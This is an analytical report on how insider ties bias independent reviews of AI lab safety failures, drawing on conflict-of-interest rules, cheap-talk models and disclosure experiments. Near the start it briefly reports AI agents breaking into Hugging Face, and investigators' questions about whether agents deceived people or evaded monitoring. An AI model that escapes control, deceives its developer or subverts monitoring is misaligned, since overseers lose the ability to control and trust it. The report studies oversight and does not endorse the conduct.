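# Handling insider bias in independent reviews of AI lab safety failures

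## What an independent review is, and who counts as an insider

An independent review of an AI safety failure is an investigation, led by people outside the company concerned, into what happened, why it happened and what should change. Reviewers need to understand large AI models well, and people who do have often worked for the company under review, have friends there, or need its permission for their next piece of research. Any of these ties could bias a reviewer's findings. This report examines how much they do so, and what an appointing body can do about it when few suitable candidates are free of such ties.

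The question of what makes a review independent became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when agents run by the AI company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reviewed the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were not paid, and their terms let OpenAI redact non-public information. Jackson and Ford objected in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) that the company had picked its own investigators and decided what they saw.

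### What an incident review does

Aviation has a settled model for independent reviews. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), air accident investigators gather and analyse information, draw conclusions about causes and contributing factors, and recommend changes where they see fit. They do not apportion blame or liability, even when they name a cause. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, gives prevention as the sole aim worldwide. The final report presents factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations, in that order, according to IATA and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). A reviewer's tie to the organisation under review can affect any of these stages, including which records she asks for, which of several causes she puts first, and how expensive a remedy she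 is willing to recommend.

Reviews of AI failures follow the same basic outline, but there is less agreement about the details. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the analysis of a single incident as a reconstruction of what happened and why, covering technical, organisational and contextual factors. For AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps), *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools an agent could reach, and "cognitive" errors such as misreading a request. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wants investigators to answer two sets of questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The first set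 covers the misbehaviour itself, including which models were involved, under what conditions, with what safeguards running, and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. The second covers root causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. To answer them, investigators would need to interview staff and work with material that belongs to the company, by running the models, reading complete transcripts and searching the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

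Testing a model before release is a different job from reviewing a failure. A tester chooses failures she can anticipate and tries to provoke them under controlled conditions, whereas a reviewer investigates a failure that has already happened and that perhaps nobody anticipated. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and about two weeks later that model was among those involved in the Hugging Face attack. The difference also matters for bias, because another team can rerun a test if it has the model, but a reviewer has to reconstruct something that happened once, and much of the result depends on her judgement about what to look at.

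A legal duty to report an incident does not amount to a review either, because the agency that receives the report learns that something went wrong but does not get an outsider's account of why. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm that has already occurred, while California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. Reports in California are ordinarily due within 15 days.

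### Conflict of interest

In medicine, the US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For an incident review, the primary interest is an accurate account of the failure. Secondary interests include money, but also professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest.

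Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it sways anybody. The committee says that finding a conflict is a judgement about the situation, not the person, though people tend to hear it as an accusation of dishonesty. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) likewise states that a conflict does not imply wrongdoing. The committee also argues against trying to settle the matter by examining motives, because an outsider can rarely establish them, a serious attempt would be intrusive, and the influence may work without the person's knowledge.

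An insider is a reviewer who has a financial, professional or personal tie to the organisation under review, or who depends on it for future access. Insider bias is any shift in the reviewer's findings caused by that tie or dependence, whether deliberate or not, though an insider may show none.

Petra, an invented reviewer, spent four years at a large AI lab, on the team that monitors its agents, and resigned fourteen months ago. She now works for a small nonprofit that tests models. She still owns shares in the lab, and two of her closest friends work on her old team. She lives with one of them. The lab's agents have done something alarming, the monitoring missed it for a week, and the lab has asked Petra to find out why.

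Petra has a conflict of interest before she reads any logs. The committee measures a conflict's severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could follow. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and depth of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on what is at stake, how widely the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent checks the work. Petra does poorly on most of these factors, and probably worst on discretion, because she decides which of several thousand transcripts to open.

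### The ties that matter

Institutions regulate financial ties first. The committee thought these were easier to measure than other interests, and so easier to regulate fairly, but not more corrupting. Petra's shares are a clear example of a financial tie, because a damning report could lower their value.

Past employment is harder to judge. *Personal and business relationships*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations on federal employees' impartiality, does not bind a private reviewer like Petra but is a useful yardstick. It lists "covered relationships" that call for caution, including those with any employer from the past year. In one example close to Petra's case, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, is assigned to investigate the brokerage house that recently employed them. Even if the employee has cut all financial ties to the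 firm, the official in charge may be unable to justify letting them take part, though the employee might properly review a routine filing by the same firm.

The hope of a future job can bias a reviewer as much as a current job can. Under the federal rules for scientific peer review, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, a reviewer who is negotiating for a job with an applicant generally has a real conflict of interest, just as a salaried employee does. Petra is not negotiating with anyone, but she may still want to go back one day, and there would be no record of that.

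Friendship and shared housing can also create a conflict of interest. NIH, the US agency that funds medical research, tells its grant reviewers to count close personal friends, along with anyone they have collaborated with in the past three years. The general federal rule lists members of an employee's household but not friends, who fall under a catch-all clause. The example given for that clause is a defence official testing a jet engine whose lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. In another example, an official may keep testing a contractor's avionics even though their adult child works there, because the child works in human resources. The work Petra's friends do therefore matters. They run the monitoring system that failed, and they could lose their jobs because of her report.

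Shared funders are a less direct connection. If a foundation funds Petra's nonprofit and also holds a stake in the lab, she has reason to worry about the foundation's reaction even if she has no dealings with the lab. The federal list doesn't include shared funders, so only the catch-all could cover them.

Shared beliefs about AI risk seem better treated as a source of bias that an appointing body should know about and balance than as a conflict of interest in the strict sense. Petra might think that her old lab is more careful than its rivals and that a harsh report would help worse companies. That belief could bias her findings as surely as owning shares could. But a note to the federal rule makes clear that the rule gives no grounds for excluding people over their political, religious or moral views. This is sensible, because excluding people with opinions about AI risk would rule out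 nearly everyone who has thought about it.

Access dependence is a reviewer's reliance on the company for the data, models or permission that her future work needs. Medicine offers less guidance here. The committee defended its focus on money partly by arguing that drug companies exert influence mainly through payments and cannot hand out professional rewards such as scientific prizes. An AI lab can come much closer to handing out such rewards. Access to an unreleased model may decide whether Petra's nonprofit has anything worth publishing next year, and the lab can withdraw that access without any money being involved.

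Accountants instead classify ties by how they can bias a reviewer. The 2025 edition of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) code names five threats: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A list of ties can miss self-review. If Petra designed part of the monitoring system, she would be judging her own work, even if she had sold her shares and no longer had friends at the lab.

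A tie can also make a reviewer harsher. An older page of NIH guidance, *COI Information*, counts longstanding scientific or personal differences with an applicant as a possible conflict. In one of the federal examples, an official who is buying a restaurant from a property developer should stay out of judging both the developer's bid for a lease and a competitor's bid. An employee of a rival lab is like that official judging the competitor's bid. Petra may have left because her managers ignored her warnings about monitoring, in which case the review is her chance to be proved right. A reader who knows only that a reviewer is a former employee can't tell whether the tie would bias her for or against the lab.

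### The remedies, from weakest to strongest

Disclosure means telling readers or the appointing body about the conflict while the reviewer stays in place. Petra adds a paragraph about her shares and her friends, but she still has all of those ties. MIT treats disclosure as the first step, then manages some conflicts and insists on eliminating others.

Recusal means withdrawing from a particular decision or case. Petra could withdraw from the whole review, or leave the monitoring failure to a colleague and review only the agents' behaviour. Federal employees are by default recused when a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, but an official can authorise them to stay if the government's need for them outweighs the doubt. The official may consider the nature of the relationship, the sensitivity of the matter, how much discretion the employee would have and how hard they would be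 to replace. In one of the rule's examples, a tax auditor whose child has just joined the audited company may finish the audit because it is nearly done, nobody else knows the case, and others will check the result. The medical committee allowed a similar exception for a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and whose help may be necessary to use it safely. Anyone who wants Petra on the review will argue that her expertise is needed too, and in a small field that will often be a fair argument.

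Divestment means selling or giving up the stake, and it works for shares but very little else. The US agriculture department's guidance page *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* covers the case of an employee who left a bidding firm two months ago, cut every tie and even moved their retirement savings. That employee still may not recommend who should win the contract unless an ethics official authorises it.

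A cooling-off period is a set time that must pass between working for an organisation and reviewing it, or the reverse. The federal period is one year. A neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations extends it to two years for someone who took a certain kind of payment from the former employer. As a matter of prudence, the Justice Department also looks beyond the first year when senior officials handle a former employer's affairs. Time weakens some ties but not others. After fourteen months, Petra would clear the ordinary period, but she would still live with her flatmate. The lengths of these periods also seem to rest more on convention than on measurement.

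The last remedy changes who appoints and pays the reviewer. European air accident law requires each member state to maintain a permanent investigation authority that has its own budget, takes instructions from nobody, and is functionally independent of any party whose interests could conflict with its task. If a body like that hired Petra, the lab could not drop her for an unwelcome finding, and a legal right to the evidence would mean she did not need the lab's goodwill to get it. This is the strongest remedy because it protects every reviewer at once. It does not replace the others, since a public body can also appoint someone who lives with a suspect.

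### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind, IESBA's term for independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that someone's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. This third party need not be an accountant, but knows the relevant facts and can weigh them.

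A reviewer can be independent in fact without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. Petra might write exactly what a stranger with her knowledge would have written, which would make her independent in fact but not in appearance. A professor who has no recorded link to the lab but privately hopes it will hire him only appears independent. Rules mostly address appearance because others can check it. The federal rule treats an employee's reputation for honesty as irrelevant for the same reason, which may seem unfair to people who admire Petra.

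The medical committee was wary of policies that contrast "perceived" conflicts with "actual" ones. Such policies lead people to conclude that a conflict is actual only when someone has given in to it, and they invite accusations of "perceived" conflicts from outsiders who know little about the case. The committee and the accountants disagree less than they seem to, because both judge the circumstances and want an informed person to do the judging. Petra's attendance at a conference dinner at the lab's expense might look bad in a headline, but an informed person would worry far more about the flat.

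### Three separate questions

Arguments about insiders often mix up three questions: whether the reviewer's tie changes the findings, whether readers correct for that change, and whether the final judgement ends up more accurate than it would under another arrangement.

Some invented numbers help to keep them apart. Suppose a perfectly informed judge would rate the lab's responsibility for the failure at 60 out of 100, and Petra's friendships lower her rating by 10, to 50. Readers who know about her friends may add 10 and arrive at 60, or add nothing and stay at 50. They may also distrust her so much that they add 30 and arrive at 80, which is further from the truth than the 50 they would have accepted if nobody had told them.

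Suppose a stranger takes Petra's place. He has no ties but does not understand the monitoring system, and he is as likely to say 30 as 90. His answers average out to the right number, so he has no bias, but each one is off by 30. Petra was off by 10 before any reader corrected her. If her friendships had moved her estimate by 40, the stranger would have been the better choice. Whether an insider helps therefore depends on whether her bias is smaller than the errors her knowledge prevents, so evidence about the bias alone is not enough to decide.

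Readers can adjust a score that seems too kind, but if Petra never asks for the log that would embarrass her flatmate, they can't correct for what the report leaves out.

Each question needs different evidence. The first requires comparing advisers who have a tie with similar advisers who don't, and the second requires comparing readers who know about the tie with readers who don't. The third requires a known right answer to score against, which researchers can easily arrange in a laboratory but rarely have after a real failure.

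## What theory predicts about biased experts and panels

Readers who know that Petra favours her old lab can't arrive at the truth by subtracting that bias from her report if she expects them to do so. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed why, using a model with one expert and one decision-maker. Much of the later theory about biased advice builds on this model.

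### One expert whose bias everyone knows

Suppose the question is how well the lab ran its monitoring, on a scale from 0 (reckless) to 1 (blameless), and every value is equally likely before the review. Petra learns the exact value. She then makes a statement that nobody can check and that brings her no reward or penalty in itself, which economists call cheap talk, and her readers settle on a rating. They want the rating to match the truth, while Petra wants it to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b, her bias, which the readers know. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual rating and the one it wants. According to *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), this version of the model is the most common in applications.

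If Petra's bias is 0.05 and the true value is 0.50, she would say 0.55 to readers who believed any number she gave. But readers expect this and subtract 0.05, so she says 0.60, and then they subtract 0.10. The exaggeration has no stopping point, so exact numbers stop being informative. Petra can still use a few coarse grades, such as "poor", "fair" and "good", provided that she never gains by picking the wrong one.

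That condition determines how wide the grades are. When readers hear a grade, their best response is the midpoint of the range it covers. If the true value is exactly on the boundary between two grades, Petra must be indifferent between them, so the rating she wants (the truth plus b) must be halfway between the two midpoints. The upper grade must therefore be 4b wider than the lower one. If the lowest grade has width w, then N grades take up Nw + 2N(N−1)b of the scale. The scale has length 1 and w must be positive, so the most grades Petra can use is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

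With a bias of 0.05, three grades fit (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6) but four do not (1.2). They run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The readers' remaining error, meaning the average squared distance between their rating and the truth, is

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3

The first term is the error that N equal grades would leave, and the second is the error added because the grades are unequal. Here the total is about 0.016. If Petra's bias is 0.2, she can use only two grades, 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1, and the error rises to about 0.061. Without advice, readers would choose 0.5 every time, for an error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Taking square roots returns these errors to the original scale. Readers typically miss by 0.13 when Petra is mildly biased, 0.25 when she is strongly biased, and 0.29 without her advice. Once her bias reaches 0.25, she can tell them nothing, even though she knows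 the exact answer.

The readers in this model know everything about Petra's bias that any disclosure could reveal, and they correct for it perfectly, so their ratings are right on average. They still lose information. If Petra gives the same grade to a lab at 0.5 and a lab at 0.9, readers can't tell the two apart, even though they know her bias.

The grades also cover the narrowest ranges at the bottom of the scale. The strongly biased Petra can credibly report that the lab did terribly, because she would never say so unless it was true. Her other grade covers everything from 0.1 to 1, so her reassurance conveys very little. This matches the intuition that a friend's criticism is more informative than a friend's praise.

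Petra gains nothing on average from being biased, since readers anticipate it. Her expected loss is theirs plus b². In this model, readers lose more by trying to correct for her bias than they would by committing to accept whatever number she gave. If they made that commitment, she would report the truth plus b, and their loss would be only b², which is 0.0025 for the mild bias and 0.04 for the strong one. But an appointing body could hardly promise to believe a reviewer who lives with one of the people under review.

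In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert knows her own bias and takes it into account when deciding what to report, but a real reviewer may be unaware of hers. A reviewer who sincerely believes 0.55 when the truth is 0.50 will not inflate her estimate to offset readers' subtracting 0.05, so readers who know the size of her bias can recover the truth. The model therefore fits a reviewer who misleads deliberately better than one whose judgment is sincerely skewed by loyalty. It also offers no way to measure b, the size of the bias, and nobody can tell from Petra's flat whether hers is 0.05 or 0.2.

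### When disclosure makes communication worse

In practice, readers rarely know an expert's bias unless the expert has to disclose it. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, compared mandatory disclosure with letting experts keep their bias private, and found many cases in which both expert and reader do better without disclosure. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, restate the main condition for this result, which is that readers don't know which way the expert leans and the bias is not too large.

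A former employee, for example, may be loyal or may have a grudge. Suppose Petra is equally likely to want the rating 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Readers who can't tell which have no basis for correcting her number, so they take it at face value, and she has no reason to exaggerate. She names the rating she wants, except near the ends of the scale, where readers' estimates never go below 0.2 or above 0.8. Their average squared error is about 0.029. If a rule forced her to reveal the direction of her bias, readers would start correcting for it, she could again convey only two grades, and the error would rise to 0.061.

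Doubt about whether a message arrived as sent can also reduce the error. In a case Blume and colleagues studied, with a known bias of 0.1, the expert can do no better than two grades and an error of 0.0308. If about one message in 126 is garbled at random, the error falls slightly, to 0.0300. Readers who hear a low grade allow for the chance that it is a mistake and respond a little more generously. The expert wanted that anyway, so she can use finer grades.

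Appointing bodies should still ask about conflicts. The decision-maker in Li and Madarász's model has only one expert, whereas an appointing body can choose someone else and needs to know about conflicts to do so. Their result is more relevant to what the published report should tell its readers, but even there it depends on readers being truly unsure which way a reviewer is biased. If most readers already assume that former employees protect the lab, much of the benefit of not disclosing is lost. Experimenters have had to measure how people actually behave after a disclosure.

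A rule that relies on people to describe their own bias has another weakness. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) shows that a lone expert won't reveal her bias truthfully if all she has to do is state it. In the running example, if Petra has a bias of 0.2 but convinces readers it is 0.05, her expected loss falls from about 0.10 to about 0.04. Readers could reward experts who admit a strong bias by letting them use more grades, but no such reward keeps both the strongly and the mildly biased expert honest. When two experts compete for the job, both can be truthful under some conditions. Disclosure rules for a single reviewer therefore work better for ties that somebody can look up, such as shares and past employment, than for private motives such as Petra's hope of returning to the lab one day.

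### Adding reputation and checking

Reviewers usually want to be hired again, and *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that this can make them less honest. In the paper's model, an adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker suspects that she might be biased towards one conclusion. Suppose Petra has no bias and finds that the monitoring was sound. If she says so, she looks like a former employee covering for her friends, so she may criticise the monitoring to protect her reputation. Readers who understand this pressure then learn less from her criticism. If she cares enough about her reputation, her report conveys nothing. In incident reviews, pressure to appear independent can therefore make a reviewer who is in fact independent less accurate.

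Concern for reputation can also encourage honesty. In the model from *Good Lies* (2019), the expert wants to seem both skilled and unbiased, and she may report truthfully if she cares enough about both. The decision-maker then gets good advice now but learns only about her ability, not her bias, which makes it harder to pick the right expert next time. If mainly biased experts would lie, a decision-maker who cares enough about future appointments may be better off when some of them lie.

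Neither result shows how much a particular reviewer cares about her reputation. The direction of the effect depends on what she wants to be known for and what readers already suspect, so it could differ between two reviewers of the same incident.

Being able to check an expert's claims changes the problem more fundamentally. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, divides most earlier theory into models of cheap talk, where statements are free and uncheckable, and models where an expert can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Kartik's own model falls between the two, since experts can lie but lying is costly. An incident review contains both checkable and uncheckable statements. Anyone with access can check a quotation from a transcript, but Petra's opinion that the failure was hard to foresee is close to cheap talk.

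If an expert can withhold evidence but not lie, her silence counts against her. Readers who know that Petra favours the lab and has seen the monitoring log will assume the worst if she leaves it out, so she does better to show them any log that is less bad than they would assume. Silence then looks even worse, and the same reasoning repeats until she has shown everything.

This argument holds only if readers are sure that she saw the log. Li and Liu drop that assumption and let their expert sometimes know nothing. Readers can't distinguish this innocent silence from concealment, and once they know which way she leans, they hold both against her. In their model, with a bias of 0.2 in either direction and all values equally likely, disclosing the direction of her bias raises readers' error from about 0.052 to 0.056 if she is informed half the time, but lowers it from about 0.028 to 0.019 if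 she is informed nine times in ten.

So the value of disclosure depends on the reviewers' access to evidence. When a company decides what its reviewers see, readers can't be sure whether a gap in the report reflects the reviewers' loyalty or missing data. Jackson and Ford complained that OpenAI had controlled access in this way. If the company can also redact the report, the gap could be a redaction. A reviewer's disclosure would be more useful if she could also state that she had received every transcript she asked for.

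In Li and Liu's model, the expert is either perfectly informed or completely ignorant, and she doesn't choose which. The model leaves out that a real reviewer partly chooses what she knows. Petra, for example, can avoid having to conceal a log by never asking for it.

### Several reviewers

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. In that case, an extended debate with a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. On this view, a friend and a critic of the lab make a better pair of reviewers than two friends.

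Adding experts can leave a decision-maker worse off. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, Kartik, Lee and Suen find that this can happen when disclosing verifiable evidence is burdensome, because under some conditions each expert discloses less when the others disclose more. For example, a reviewer who expects a colleague to spend a week documenting a monitoring failure may decide not to do it herself.

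Krishna and Morgan's experts are strategic, but they don't make honest mistakes, and mistakes are the usual reason for having a panel. A simple statistical model covers that case. Let each reviewer's estimate equal the truth, plus a bias B that all the members share, plus a personal error that averages zero and has variance s². Averaging n estimates leaves B untouched. If the personal errors are unrelated, averaging cuts their variance to s²/n. But people who trained on the same team tend to make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n−1) covariances of rs², all divided by n². Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the panel:

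B² + s²(1 + (n−1)r)/n

The numbers in the table are invented. An insider has a bias of 0.5 and a personal error of 1, and any two insiders' errors are correlated at 0.5. An outsider has no bias but knows less, and so has a personal error of 1.2, which is unrelated to anyone else's.

| Panel | Squared bias | Personal error left after averaging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five insiders | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
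| Two outsiders | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Five insiders, if their bias is only 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Two outsiders, if their personal error is 1.4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Two outsiders and one insider | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Three outsiders | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A single insider is a better reviewer than a single outsider, with an error of 1.25 against 1.44. But two outsiders do better than five insiders, or even five hundred, because adding insiders can never reduce a panel's error below B² + rs², which is 0.75 here. This result reverses if the insiders' bias falls from 0.5 to 0.3, or if the outsiders' personal error rises from 1.2 to 1.4, and nobody choosing a panel could tell these cases apart in advance. If a panel of two outsiders adds a third member, an insider is slightly more useful than another outsider, because she knows more and the other two dilute her bias.

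Readers who knew the insiders' bias exactly could subtract it, which would leave an error of 0.60 and make the five insiders more accurate than the two outsiders. Disclosure is meant to allow this correction, but the correction works only if the bias stays the same when readers adjust for it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert changes what she says in response to the adjustment.

The formula treats a review as a single number that the members estimate separately and average with equal weight. Members of real panels talk to each other, defer to whoever knows the system best, and write their findings in prose. The formula also doesn't supply values for B, s and r, although studies of peer review have measured parts of the trade-off between expertise and bias.

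Agreement within a panel is a poor guide to its squared error. Suppose readers estimate that error from how much the members' estimates differ, treating the estimates as independent. For the five insiders, they would get about 0.10 on average, when the true value is 0.85, because shared errors and shared bias don't show up as disagreement. For the two outsiders, they would get 0.72 on average, which is correct. Five insiders who agree could therefore look far more reliable than two outsiders who disagree, and still be less accurate.

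## Laboratory experiments on people who disclose a conflict

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert and her readers both know exactly how biased she is, and the readers correct for it perfectly. In laboratory experiments, people are not very good at judging their own bias or correcting for someone else's. This matters for policy because disclosure is the one constant in policies on conflicts of interest, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*.

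### Bias that people sincerely believe

People who work for one side tend to come to believe that side's case, even when they are paid to be accurate. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), gave both sides in a mock lawsuit the same case file and asked them to predict what a judge would award. People playing the plaintiff predicted more than people playing the defendant. The gap shrank when participants read the file before learning which side they were on.

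Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for the same effect in professionals. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules left room for argument. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company's auditors also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.08, where researchers usually require less than 0.05).

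The gap of eight percentage points is small, but the manipulation was also weak, since the auditors had no real client and no fee at stake. They also had reason to watch for bias in their own judgments, because all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

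In a second experiment, Moore and his co-authors put 112 members of the public into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their own side, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation given by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had already seen their own client's valuation, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for this.

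The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated the effect. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a $7.8 million gap. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right. Petra's sincere assurance that she had put her friendships aside would therefore be weak evidence that she had.

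Neither financial incentives nor acquaintance with the principal made a significant difference to these private valuations. In the second experiment, some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their principal got a better price, and some depended on their principal for future business. In the third, some agents never met their principal, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Agents who never met their principal were less biased (by $1.4 million on average, against $3.5 million for the rest), but the difference could have been due to chance. With only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and a few minutes' chat about hobbies creates a much weaker tie than sharing a flat. Still, working for one side was enough to bias people who had no other tie to it. A stranger whom a lab hires to review its own failure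 could be biased in the same way.

### The jar of coins

The best-known experiment on disclosing a conflict is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name describes it in full. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates, some acting as advisers and the others as estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing it held between $10 and $30, and each wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled these suggestions and gave one to each estimator. The estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and wrote down their own estimates.

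Estimators could earn $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, and less the further out they were, with nothing for an error above $5. The advisers' pay also depended on what the estimator wrote, but the rule differed between three conditions:

- With no conflict, advisers earned the most when the estimate was accurate, and a note told the estimator this.
- With a hidden conflict, advisers earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. The estimator did not know.
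- With a disclosed conflict, advisers had the same incentive to push the estimate up, and a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator about it.

Every adviser also wrote down a private best guess and could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. This let the experimenters compare what advisers believed with what they told the estimators. The true values averaged $18.16.

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
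|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a hidden conflict inflated their private guess by a little over $3, and those with a disclosed conflict by about $7. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. Disclosure raised suggestions by $4.00 and estimates by $1.33.

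Individual estimators missed by more in the disclosed condition than in either of the other conditions, although their average estimate was only two cents below the true mean. The average was close partly because estimates that were too high offset others that were too low. The task also had a flaw, since most people undervalue jars of coins. Advisers with no conflict guessed about $2.50 too low, so some of the conflicted advisers' exaggeration moved estimators closer to the truth. When the researchers treated the unconflicted advisers' guesses as the true values, disclosure reduced estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42, a statistically significant drop. With the actual values, the drop from $1.59 to $1.25 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

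The evidence that disclosure increased exaggeration is therefore stronger than the evidence that it cost estimators money. Even so, the finding on exaggeration comes from only 43 advisers, and the researchers excluded two suggestions from one person who had valued one jar at a cent and another at $4,000.

A second experiment in the thesis, with 261 people, fixed several of these problems. The estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people judged more accurately than jars of coins. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion from $236,138 to $255,394. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but their earnings still fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. Estimators whose advisers had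 no conflict earned $1.86. Learning the true price after some of the rounds didn't significantly help.

Cain cautions against concluding from this that disclosure is generally harmful. It should help readers who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors or experienced attorneys. *A study of house prices* (2010), a University of Chicago press release about the team's next paper, quotes the researchers as saying that the benefits "may outweigh the risks" if nobody treats disclosure as a substitute for removing the conflict and readers can understand what is disclosed.

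### Moral licensing and strategic exaggeration

Cain and his co-authors offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The first is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has disclosed a conflict feels less guilty about exaggerating because she thinks the estimator has had fair warning. The second is strategic exaggeration, in which the adviser expects the estimator to discount her suggestion and raises it to compensate. The coin experiment can't distinguish between them, because both predict higher suggestions after disclosure.

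An appointing body would want to know which explanation is right. If disclosing her conflict makes Petra feel free to slant her report, it might help to remind her that readers will rely on it whatever she has disclosed. If she exaggerates because she expects readers to discount what she says, letting them check her claims against the transcripts would probably help more than a reminder.

In principle, an experimenter could separate the two explanations. If the estimator had read the warning but had to use the adviser's number anyway, the adviser would have no discount to offset, so any extra exaggeration would suggest licensing. If nobody had given a warning but the adviser expected the estimator to discount her number for some unrelated reason, any extra exaggeration would suggest strategy. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) devotes two studies to these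 mechanisms and keeps both in its account of why disclosure backfires. The two are compatible, since an adviser could feel no guilt about exaggerating and also exaggerate to offset an expected discount.

Moral licensing is the shakier explanation. The general idea, according to Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) in *Moral Licensing*, is that people keep a kind of "moral balance sheet" and allow themselves some bad behaviour after good behaviour, but many online studies have failed to reproduce this effect. A meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), tested whether the effect is larger when other people are watching and, as its title indicates, found that observation matters. If so, licensing may have more to do with reputation than with conscience. These problems weaken one proposed reason why advisers exaggerated more after disclosing, but not the finding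 that they did.

### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

The advisers in the coin and house experiments could not get rid of their conflict. When Sah and Loewenstein let advisers do so in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), disclosure improved the advice.

The task was to estimate how many of the 900 dots on a grid were filled in. Advisers saw the whole grid and knew the answer, while advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for a guess within 10 of the true number. In the first experiment, every adviser earned $5 if the advisee's guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. In the other two, advisers could choose to be rewarded either $10 for a guess at least 100 too high or $5 for an accurate one. The third experiment also had a condition in which disclosure was voluntary.

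| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers with a conflict | Average advice above true number | Guesses within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No choice (97 pairs) | None | 100% | 29 | 27% |
| | Required | 100% | 92 | 13% |
| 2. Choice (101 pairs) | None | 63% | 62 | 14% |
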